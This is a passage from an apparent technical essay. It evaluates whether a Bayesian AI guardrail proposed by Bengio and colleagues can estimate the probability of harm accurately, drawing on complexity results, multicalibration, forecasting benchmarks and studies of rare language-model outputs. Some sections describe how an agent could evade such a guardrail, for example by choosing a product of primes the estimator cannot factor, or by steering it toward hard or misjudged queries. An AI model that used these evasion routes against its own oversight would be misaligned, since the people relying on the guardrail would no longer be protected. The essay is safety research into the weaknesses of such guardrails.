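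Testing the 2026 design in this way would also take a lot of computation. A coverage test takes relatively little for a network that accepts any data set as input. Hermans and colleagues needed about 200 days of processor time to test such a method on their common benchmarks, compared with 2,800 days for methods that have to start again for each data set. Bengio and colleagues' predictor trains on one fixed data set, so a full test would mean simulating many data sets and training a new predictor on each. Even then, the test would measure the training procedure, and the one predictor in use could by chance be worse than the procedure usually produces.

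The most direct test compares a network with the exact posterior in cases where someone can calculate it. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) does this for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained on about 7.7 million simulated tasks. Its predictions were close to the exact Bayesian ones, but the gap grew with the number of input dimensions and with the number of task clusters in the prior. The second trend is relevant to missing modes because each cluster is a possible explanation that the network has to account for.

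*Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a problem in which the network must estimate many unknown quantities at once and also infer their prior. The transformer was very close to the exact Bayesian estimator in the three versions where that estimator was easy to compute. On data sets longer than those in training, the transformer behaved as if it had raised the likelihood to some power α, so that each observation counted for more or less than it should. If α were one half, the probability that the tank is corroded after twelve readings would be 46% instead of 74%, and the harm probability would be 14% instead of 22%. A guardrail whose data keep accumulating after training would face this problem.

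Hu and colleagues first tested a language model with six billion parameters on a problem with a known answer, generating a random integer between 0 and 100. The original model strongly favoured some numbers, with a divergence of 3.37 from the uniform distribution. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximise a reward, taught it to give valid numbers but left the distribution highly skewed, because all valid numbers earned the same reward. After GFlowNet training, the divergence fell to about 0.0001. Missing even one integer would have given a divergence of about 0.01, so the model was producing all of them.

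A divergence of 0.0001 is still too large for some guardrails. A network could have the same divergence if it missed a theory with a posterior of 1 in 10,000 and was exactly right about the rest. If that theory predicted harm with certainty, the network would understate the probability of harm by 10^-4, which is 10,000 times the limit of 10^-8 per action for a system that takes a million actions a day.

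Hu and colleagues also used the method on problems without a known answer, such as finding the chain of reasoning that connects a question to its answer. With 10 labelled examples, their model distinguished subjective statements from objective ones 10.9 percentage points more accurately than a model with standard fine-tuning. On integer arithmetic with 50 worked examples, it outperformed standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by 63%. These results show that approximate posteriors are useful, but they don't measure how close the approximation was, because answers can improve even if the model misses many valid chains of reasoning.

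### Where the 2026 paper assumes convergence

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume, without proof, that training reaches the posterior. Under their Assumption 4.13, the error falls below a shrinking tolerance δ on all but a shrinking share of queries.

Proposition 4.14, which states that overconfident reports become rare, follows from the assumption in one step. A network that reports less than 5% when P_n is above 10% has an error of more than 5 percentage points, so once δ falls below that, every such query belongs to the share that is shrinking to zero. The proof is correct, but the proposition rules out errors like the missing mode above, where the network reports almost 0 and P_n is 0.2, only because the assumption already does.

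The same assumption supports Claim 4.18, which justifies the guardrail's safety margin of δ. Developers need a value for δ to apply the claim, but the paper does not give one. The training loss can be a misleading guide. In the example with A and B, a margin based on the loss would be close to zero, while the true error is 0.2.

Proposition 4.16 concerns statements whose truth can be deduced from the data. From the requirement that only P_n has zero loss, and without citing Assumption 4.13, its proof concludes that the network approaches P_n on every query given enough computation. But training may not find the network with the lowest loss, even if there is only one. Under the same requirement, any sequence of networks whose loss tends to zero must approach P_n, so the missing step is to show that training drives the loss to zero. That loss has to cover all queries, including those that never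 come up in training.

In Appendix C.2, Bengio and colleagues address the objection that exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable. They reply that their accuracy guarantees hold only in the limit of enough data and computation, which is standard in learning theory. For a real system, they recommend a margin for approximation error and abstaining when uncertainty is large. They also rely on an "Explainer", a second network that proposes relevant statements for the predictor to assess and average over before it answers. These measures are sensible for errors that show up as uncertainty. But a network that misses a mode of the posterior is confident, so it does not abstain, and averaging over more explanations helps only if the Explainer proposes the missing one.

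## When is the computation tractable?

The accuracy guarantees hold only in the limit, so the proposal's practical value depends on how much computation a given accuracy takes. Computer scientists have studied this question for decades using Bayesian networks, which are unrelated to neural networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and a table of probabilities for each variable. For the tank, one arrow runs from its condition to the gauge reading and another from its condition to a rupture. The diagram and tables form a complete theory, but computing a probability from them can still be infeasible.

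### What the hardness results cover

In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. If a method could handle every Bayesian network in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, thousands of other hard problems could also be solved that efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the proof works because a network can encode a satisfiability problem, which asks whether any setting of some switches satisfies a list of rules. Suppose each switch is set by a fair coin flip and harm occurs whenever all the rules are satisfied. The probability of harm is then the fraction of settings that satisfy all the rules, which is above zero only if such a setting exists.

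Counting the settings that satisfy every rule can be hard even when finding one is easy. If every rule has the form "switch 1 or switch 2 is on", turning on all the switches satisfies them all. But in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, Roth (1993) showed that counting is intractable even for rules of this kind, and that approximating the count is also intractable for most of the restricted kinds of rules he studied. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) found that several popular relaxations of the counting problem don't make it efficient to solve either.

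A guardrail can work with an approximate answer, so results on approximation matter more than results on exact computation. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* organizes these results, which depend on whether the probability is conditional and how we measure the error.

| Probability | Error that the method guarantees | Is there an efficient method for all networks? |
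|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Absolute, if not extremely small | Yes, by simulation |
| Unconditional | Ratio | No |
| Conditional | Absolute, at any level below 0.5 | No |
| Conditional | Ratio | No |

Each "no" assumes the standard conjecture that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. The "yes" comes from simulating the network and counting the harmful outcomes. Ten thousand simulated cases give the probability of harm to within about 0.01, however large the network is. Guaranteeing an estimate within a fixed ratio of the true probability is harder, because such an estimate would reveal whether the probability is exactly zero.

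The guardrail has to estimate the conditional probability of harm given the data, the context and the action. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the third row in 1993. Their result means that no efficient method can guarantee an error below 0.5 for every network, and always answering 0.5 already guarantees an error of at most 0.5. The result holds even when there is only one observation and no variable has more than three arrows pointing to it. Huggins adds that, under a similar conjecture, it also holds for randomized methods.

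A small example shows why conditioning makes such a difference. A plant has 57 switches and a valve, all set by fair coin flips. An alarm sounds if the valve is open and the first 50 switches satisfy some complicated rules, or if the valve is closed and all 57 switches are off. If N settings of the first 50 switches satisfy the rules, the probability that the valve is open, given that the alarm sounded, is 128N / (128N + 1). This is 0 if N is zero and at least 0.992 otherwise, so we could use any estimate within 0.49 of the right answer to determine whether the rules have a solution. Simulation doesn't help, because if N is 1, the alarm sounds about once in 2 × 10^15 simulated cases.

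That last problem is severe for a guardrail. If we simulate cases and keep only those that match the observations, the number of runs we need is inversely proportional to the probability of the observations. A guardrail's observations are its whole data set, which is extremely improbable in advance under almost any theory.

All these results are worst-case. They show that no efficient method handles every network, though many networks are easy. A guardrail only needs to handle the questions that come up, but an agent trying to get past it would have a reason to propose actions that raise hard ones.

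### Networks that are easy

Exact inference is fast when a network's structure is close to a tree. A chain of 1,000 yes-or-no variables has 2^1000 settings, but each variable depends only on the previous one, so a computer can pass results along the chain in about a thousand small steps. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. The time for exact inference grows linearly with the number of variables but exponentially with the treewidth. With yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 40, the largest table in the calculation has about 2 trillion entries.

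Conversely, *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) proves that no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can be efficient on those with large treewidth. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case. Special algorithms might still exploit some other structure. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) suggests that, if a recent conjecture holds, deterministic algorithms also need memory exponential in a related measure called pathwidth.

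The other easy case depends on the probabilities instead of the structure. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gives an efficient randomized method for networks without extreme conditional probabilities. The method depends on the largest factor by which a variable's causes can change the probability of one of its values. In the tank example, this factor is 30, because a corroded tank is 30 times as likely to rupture as a sound one. The probabilities can be small as long as the factor is not too large. Huggins concludes that inference is hard because of determinism, since a strict rule, under which harm is certain in one condition and impossible in all others, makes the factor infinite.

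This suits guardrails badly, because a guardrail is most useful when one hidden condition changes the risk enormously. Kwisthout also notes that the guarantee requires few observations. The method weights each simulated case by how well it predicts the observations, and each observation can multiply the ratio between the largest and smallest weights by the same kind of factor. For gauge readings, the factor is 3, so with twelve readings the weights can differ by a factor of up to about 530,000.

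Rare harms require even more computation. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that simulation methods have trouble with probabilities close to zero. Estimating a probability to within about 10% of its value takes roughly 100 simulated cases in which the harm occurs. If the probability is 10^-8, one query takes about 10 billion simulated cases.

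### Enough parameters may be too many

Amortized inference can save a lot of work by moving most of the computation into training, but it does not make the worst case tractable. However long it was trained, a network of manageable size could not answer every conditional query about Bayesian networks of a given size unless another widely believed conjecture is false.

This doesn't contradict the universal approximation theorems, because they put no limit on the network's size. Suppose harm depends on 100 yes-or-no facts. A network with one internal unit for each combination could store every answer, but it would need about 10^30 units. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all yes-or-no functions need circuits whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. So the theorems can guarantee arbitrary accuracy with enough parameters even when the network would be too large to build.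 If the compute needed doubles with each extra input, a thousandfold increase in compute handles only ten more inputs.

The functions that matter in practice may have far more structure than a random function. But even when a small network can compute a function, there may be no feasible way to find that network by training. For example, if a program's behaviour depends on a secret 128-bit key through a cipher, a small network with the key built in would predict the program perfectly. If the cipher is secure, no feasible amount of training on the program's recorded behaviour would find that network.

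### A harm that depends on a factor

Suppose a control program overfills the corroded tank only if a certain 617-digit number M, the product of two large primes, has a factor in a specified range. The program and M are both public, so whether the tank will be overfilled can be deduced from them, and no further observation would help. If an overfilled tank is sure to rupture, the posterior probability P_n is exactly 0 or 1. But no known method can factor such a number on ordinary computers in a reasonable time.

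Suppose that when people choose such primes at random, one of them falls in the range 1% of the time. An estimator that can't factor M should report 1%, and training on log loss would lead it to do so. Always reporting 1% gives an average loss of 0.056 nats, compared with 0.138 for always reporting one in a million. An estimator that could factor M would have zero loss, because P_n is 0 or 1 in each case, so the 1% is always off by either 0.01 or 0.99. At most, the 1% means that harm occurs in 1% of the cases that the estimator can't tell apart with the computation it has.

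That meaning no longer holds when someone else chooses the cases. Multiplying two primes is easy, so an agent can pick a prime in the range, multiply it by another and put the product in the program. The estimator still outputs 1%, a guardrail with a 5% threshold allows the action, and the tank ruptures. More compute would help only if it were enough to factor the product.

The estimate therefore has to take into account where the number came from. If the estimator gives a 10% probability to the theory that the agent chose M to cause a rupture, its estimate rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%, and the guardrail blocks the action. The estimator can do this without factoring anything, but only if it includes that theory in its calculation.

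The Explainer in the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues helps partly. They compare the statements it proposes to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct guess can. If the Explainer proposed the right factor, the predictor could check it by division and report a probability near 1. But the Explainer would have to find that factor among about 10^306 primes of that length. The method works for questions whose answers have short justifications that a network can learn to find. A rupture caused by the agent's choice of M would be close to an honest mistake due to lack of compute, which the safety theorem doesn't cover.

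### Predictions that no available test can fault

Multicalibration describes more precisely what such limited predictions can guarantee. It requires a predictor to be calibrated within each group from a chosen collection, such as old tanks, tanks at high pressure and tanks that a particular agent wants to fill. A network that outputs 2% for every tank fails this requirement if old tanks rupture 10% of the time.

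*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) states a related goal in terms of tests. Nature draws a case and an outcome, harm or no harm. The predictor is then given a case drawn in the same way, and someone generates an outcome at random using the predictor's probability. A test, which the paper calls a distinguisher, looks at a case and an outcome and answers yes or no. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests, with error ε, if for every test in the class

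|Pr(yes, with nature's outcome) − Pr(yes, with the predictor's outcome)| ≤ ε

The paper defines four versions, which differ in how much access the test has to the predictor. In the most demanding version, the test has the predictor's code.

In the factoring example, a constant estimate of 1% passes every feasible test on randomly chosen numbers, provided that no feasible computation beats the base rate. On the agent's numbers, a simple test that answers yes when this agent acts and harm follows would reveal the error. This works only if the class of tests includes that one, the cases include the agent's actions, and somebody has recorded the harm.

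The error ε also averages over all cases. If the agent is responsible for one case in 10,000 and all its actions cause harm while the predictor predicts a 1% chance of harm, the test's two probabilities differ by 0.000099. A predictor with an ε of 0.001 can therefore be wrong about all of those actions. Protecting small groups requires a much smaller ε, or a definition that measures the error within each group.

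Achieving these properties is easier than finding the true probabilities. One standard algorithm starts with any predictor, looks for a group in which the cases given a certain probability have a different frequency of harm, and shifts the predictions for those cases to match. If each correction covers at least 1% of all cases and the predicted probability differed from the frequency by at least 0.01, it lowers the average squared error by at least 0.01 × 0.01², or one millionth. The average squared error is always between 0 and 1, so the algorithm makes at most a million corrections, no matter how many groups there are.

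The number of records needed also grows slowly with the number of tests. With 1.8 million records, we can estimate how often one test returns yes to within 0.001, with 95% confidence. Doing this for a million tests at once takes about 8.8 million records. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) relates the number of samples needed to metric entropy, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different members of a class. Rare harms still require many records. If a group contains one case in 1,000 and has a harm probability of 10^-4, seeing 100 harms in it takes about a billion records.

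Two papers from 2026 give both upper and lower bounds on the number of samples that multicalibration needs. For the lower bound, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) designs groups for which any multicalibrated predictor would reveal a hidden message exactly. Recovering the message takes many samples, so multicalibration does too, whatever the algorithm. For the upper bound, it converts a method that makes predictions one case at a time into a single predictor by averaging. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the approach to quantities with several levels, such as a variance, which depends on the mean. It also gives an implementation that runs in polynomial time if it has access to an optimization oracle.

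The remaining computational difficulty is in the oracle, which has to find the worst group in the collection. A computer can check a thousand groups one by one, but finding the worst one is a hard learning problem if the collection contains every group that a small program can define. Developers can choose an easier collection, but the guarantee then covers only the patterns they thought to include, and an agent could find and exploit a pattern outside the collection.

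### What a tractable guardrail would need

The most developed requirement for tractability is that queries share structure. If the same facts about corrosion matter for thousands of decisions, a network can learn them once. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that successes with amortized inference on causal structures and with language models suggest the approach is feasible, and that conventional sampling methods could assist it. Those successes are evidence about the problems people have tried, but they don't establish how the computation grows for a world model as broad as the proposal needs.

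Theories would also have to be partial. A complete theory of everything in the data is too large to handle, and most of it has nothing to do with the tank. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues call for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such bounds would also help with tiny priors. If the relevant part of a 100-bit theory takes 20 bits, its prior is about 10^-6 instead of 10^-30. At a δ of 5%, the cutoff α for plausible theories could then be just under 5 × 10^-8 instead of 4 × 10^-32.

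They have not derived such a bound, and the existing proof doesn't carry over directly. It relies on complete theories being mutually exclusive, so that their posteriors add up to at most 1. Partial theories can be true together, as with "the tank is corroded" and "the weld is faulty". Finding the posterior of a partial theory also requires adding up the posteriors of all the complete theories that contain it, which is the original counting problem.

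Finding the most cautious plausible theory is much harder than approximating the posterior, and further from being solved. Drawing 10,000 theories from the posterior is enough to estimate the average harm probability to within about 0.01. But a theory with a posterior probability of 0.0005 appears on average once in 2,000 draws, so finding it with 95% confidence takes about 6,000. At an α of 4 × 10^-32, finding a theory near the cutoff with the same confidence would take almost 10^32 draws.

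Bengio and colleagues suggest using amortized inference for the search as well, by sampling theories at a low temperature to concentrate the samples on the highest-scoring theories. A related approach is to sample theories as if the action were known to have caused harm. For the three theories in the earlier example, this raises C, which predicts harm with probability 0.6, from 0.1% of the samples to 24%. But it requires conditioning on a rare event, which is hard in general.

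Results on a similar search, for the most probable explanation of some evidence, support this. In *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout argued that four ways of approximating that explanation are all intractable in general. The search is tractable if the treewidth is small, the variables have few possible values and the best explanation has a high probability. A guardrail often has to find a theory with a low posterior, so the last condition may not hold.

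A running estimate of error would show when to stop computing. The textbook section *Probabilistic Inference* describes methods that give a guaranteed range for a probability and narrow it as they run. It contrasts these with methods that guarantee a small error most of the time and methods that guarantee nothing about their error. A trained network on its own belongs in the last group because its output gives no bound on its error.

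Guaranteed ranges are possible for small problems but widen quickly as data accumulate. Suppose we have examined the theories "sound" and "corroded" and reserved 1% of the prior for unexamined theories. After two steady readings, the harm probability must be between 2.7% and 4.5%, even if the unexamined theories predicted both readings perfectly and make harm certain. After six steady readings and six drops, the range is 0.1% to 99.6%. Neither examined theory gave that exact sequence a high probability, so an unexamined theory that predicted it perfectly would now have most of the posterior probability. To keep the range narrow, a computer would have to examine more theories as it receives more data, or prove that the remaining ones can't fit the data.

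The last requirement is that the system abstain on hard cases. The 2026 design has a "noprediction" output that can trigger a safe fallback, but the system has to recognise which cases are hard. An estimate of 1% that comes from extensive knowledge of tanks looks the same as an estimate of 1% that comes from being unable to factor M. Computing for longer to see whether the estimate moves would not identify the factoring case as hard, because the estimate would stay at 1% until the computation found a factor.

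The guardrail could instead block any program whose behaviour it can't determine unless the agent supplies a proof. For M, the complete factorization would be enough, and a computer can check it in a fraction of a second. For a chemical plant or a market, there may be no comparable proof that an action is safe.

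## How accurate are the probabilities that current networks give?

The hardness results concern worst cases, so trained networks might still estimate many probabilities well. Most measurements of their accuracy come from language models. Developers train these models to predict text and then usually train them further by reinforcement learning, but not to approximate a posterior over theories, so the measurements are only indirect evidence about Bengio's proposal.

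### Forecasts of real events

Questions about future events make a good test because the answers can't be in the training data. ForecastBench, a benchmark that began in 2024, poses 500 questions per round. Half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. A program generates the other half from data such as share prices and records of armed conflicts.

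*ForecastBench* (2024) initially tested 17 language models using the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which collects published scores, gives 0.096 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests), 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best model. That model could see the crowd's forecast, and the best model without access to that forecast scored 0.136.

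By July 2026, AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with searches for recent news. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest gap in either direction.

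The superforecasters gave their forecasts in July 2024, and the newer AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* called this a race against a frozen human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasting services, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

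Market questions add a complication, because the question sets include the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 423,396 forecasts on market questions with known outcomes. The post is pseudonymous but explains its method and links to its code. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

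ForecastBench now reports an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier), after adjusting for difficulty. A perfect forecaster scores 100 and, as Epoch AI explains, an uninformed guess scores 50. The table converts the index values for market questions back into Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
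| Someone who copies the price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| The benchmark's own models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |

Without the market price, the benchmark's own models did little better than always answering 50%. They lacked the search tools that the leading systems use, so the last row probably understates what an AI system can do without a market price. But a guardrail would have no such price to start from, because there is no market on whether an agent's next action will cause harm, such as rupturing a tank.

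Like log loss, Brier scores don't measure how far a forecaster's probabilities are from the true ones, because they also depend on how unpredictable the events are.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI programs (bots) with people on identical questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on the other questions. The score for each question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability, so it is negative when the bots gave that outcome a lower probability. The bots' average score was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 a year earlier.

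On yes-or-no questions, one point equals 0.01 nats of log loss. The bots averaged −2.51 points on the 63 yes-or-no questions, so their log loss was about 0.025 nats higher than the professionals'. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported an overall score of −0.26 for the next tournament (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four individual places.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, its developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results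 to exhibition matches, even though its author works with one of the competing AI companies and so has little reason to play the results down.

A guardrail needs the probability of harm if the agent takes a particular action, but forecasting contests provide little evidence of how well AI systems answer conditional questions like this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Newer systems have probably improved, but the experts quoted in the article still thought they were worse than top superforecasters.

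Even a good conditional forecast might not predict the effect of an action. If engineers fill old tanks only after a thorough inspection, ruptures may be rare among the old tanks they fill. A forecast based on those tanks would understate the risk when an agent fills an old tank without an inspection.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show that a forecaster's low probabilities are right. A forecaster could match superforecasters overall and be badly wrong about almost every disaster, because the Brier score barely distinguishes one low probability from another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which reports a system indistinguishable from superforecasters, gives the example of a ForecastBench question on whether an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country will be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Suppose the true probability is 1% and a forecaster answers 0.01%.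 This hundredfold error raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0001, whereas the gap between superforecasters and the public in 2024 was 0.025.

### Calibration, model size and reinforcement learning

Recent calibration results conflict. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The events happened 40% of the time, so always answering 40% would have given a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat that, with about 0.226. GPT-5.2's score works out to about 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

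*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used 1,367 events and found that all the models it selected had a lower calibration error than the market. It still concluded that accurate forecasting was difficult for them. A network can have a low calibration error and still forecast poorly, for example by always outputting the base rate.

The wording of the prompt also affects calibration. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), GPT-4.1 was close to perfectly calibrated for forecasts up to about 70% and overconfident above that. Two Claude Sonnet models became extremely underconfident when the prompt asked for the forecast as a narrative, giving 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. A language model's calibration result therefore applies only to the wording that was tested, and developers who reword a guardrail's question would have to measure calibration again.

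In earlier work on factual questions, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and that larger models were better calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on such questions, but that later training, which included reinforcement learning, made its calibration worse.

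The usual reward explains why this can happen. Suppose a model gives 60% to answer A and 40% to answer B, and each answer is right that often. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, always answering A earns the highest average reward. Training then pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning caused a similar distortion in Hu and colleagues' random-integer test. A reward based on a proper scoring rule would not distort a stated probability in this way.

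Since then, developers have used much more reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. The 300-question Kalshi study attributed GPT-5.2's poor calibration to extended reasoning, but it compared GPT-5.2 with other companies' models, so it couldn't isolate the cause. Metaculus made a better comparison in spring 2026 by running eight models at standard and higher reasoning settings with the same prompt. All eight scored better at the higher setting, which would happen about once in 256 times if the setting made no difference. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points.

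The Metaculus score is logarithmic, so it would have penalized severe overconfidence. The result suggests that more reasoning usually improves forecasts despite any harm to calibration. But all eight pairs answered the same questions. Each pair also differs in how much a trained model reasons, not in whether it had reinforcement learning, so we can't use the comparison to determine how reinforcement learning affects probabilities.

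Size and capability may also affect accuracy differently for common and extreme outcomes. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) examined epidemic forecasts that give a range of outcomes, including a value that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. More capable models did better when it scored the forecasts at a single conventional threshold, but worse when it scored the same forecasts with the upper tail included.

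According to the paper, more capable models detect signs of growth more precisely and raise their upper estimates more. This helps when an outbreak becomes large, but it hurts more in the common cases where it doesn't. In a guardrail, overestimating harm in this way would tend to block safe actions, which is less dangerous than allowing harmful ones. It is more worrying that the usual score ranked the models in the wrong order for accuracy in the tail.

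Studies of other kinds of network rarely look far into the tail either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested networks that forecast time series, such as sales or temperatures. Models that were overconfident in general tended to be even more overconfident at the 10% and 90% points of their forecasts. The paper did not test points further into the tails, but suggested that future work test the 0.1% and 99.9% points. Even a probability of 0.1% is far from those that matter for catastrophic harm.

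### Probabilities of rare outputs

A separate line of research estimates how often a language model produces a very rare output. This differs from the probability that a model gives for an event in the world, but it could still help with a guardrail, because a guardrail's worst failure, a very low estimate of harm for a dangerous action, is also a rare output.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center tested methods for estimating how likely a small transformer is to produce a rare output. The transformers had one, two or four layers, and their inputs were drawn at random from eight simple distributions, such as strings of English words. An output counted as rare if a particular token, which was seldom the model's most probable next token, became so. Wu and Hilton found the correct probabilities by running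 each model on 4.3 billion inputs, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the event.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a token always appears after a certain rare word and never elsewhere, and the word occurs in one input in ten million. If we sample so that 10% of inputs contain the word, it appears a million times more often than normal, so we count each hit as one millionth of a hit. In 1,000 inputs we would expect 100 hits, and the estimate would be 100 × 10^-6 / 1,000, or 10^-7. To find such inputs, Wu and Hilton use the model's gradients to estimate how changing each token would affect the target's score.

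The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The simpler one measures how far the target token's score falls below the highest score, and fits a bell curve to these gaps. The other splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from each sample with the second part from every sample. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is right only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

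To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton needed a score that is sensitive to ratios. If p is the right probability and q the estimate, their loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and about 1.4 for one ten times too high. This suits a guardrail, because underestimates are the dangerous errors there. All four methods beat the best constant guess, and importance sampling generally beat extrapolation.

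The experiment included events with a probability of about 10^-9, roughly 15,000 times rarer than one in 65,536, but under very favourable conditions. The inputs came from a known distribution with independent tokens, and a computer could check exactly whether the event had occurred. Even the reference values were noisy for the rarest events, since an event with a probability of 10^-9 occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

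*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the event and so estimates its probability as zero. Extrapolation mostly overestimates rare events, because uncorrelated parts of a model's activity can still be dependent.

The same paper proposes breaking a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It defines levels of a score that rises as the model gets closer to the event, estimates the probability of reaching each level from the one before, and multiplies the results. An event with a probability of 10^-9 might need nine levels, each with a probability of one in ten. With 1,000 independent samples per level, the error would be about 10% per level and about 28% overall. Ordinary sampling would need about 13 billion runs for the same accuracy. But the method works only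 if the score rises gradually towards the event. It fails if a hidden trigger causes the output and the score doesn't change until the trigger appears.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general procedure for defining a rare event, estimating its probability and collecting examples, using a function that steers sampling towards the event. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of a brief first test and similarities between prompts to choose which prompts to sample again, without estimating the probability of failure. This can find failures within a fixed budget, but it doesn't show how many remain.

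### Forecasting failures from small samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, addresses the more realistic problem of predicting the worst failure in a large deployment from a much smaller test. For each query, the researchers measured the probability that the model's answer shows a given behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This probability, which they call the elicitation probability, can be above zero even when the model refuses every time in an ordinary test.

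The method uses the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. It converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line between this score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts the highest elicitation probability among many more queries. A result from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, justifies the line for a broad class of distributions.

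For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. On the line through these points, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the probability by two thirds.

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |

In this example, a test of 1,000 queries would probably show no failures, but the worst query among 100,000 would cause a failure about once in 60 attempts.

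Jones and colleagues tested forecasts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 queries and used 100, 500 or 1,000 of them to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this on two Claude models and the base models behind them. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

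The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Jones and colleagues point out that using only ten data points makes the forecasts sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

In the misuse experiments, the best result was for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of which were within a factor of ten. Across all the behaviours studied, the forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that nobody adapts their queries to the model's answers. An agent that searches for misjudged actions would violate this assumption.

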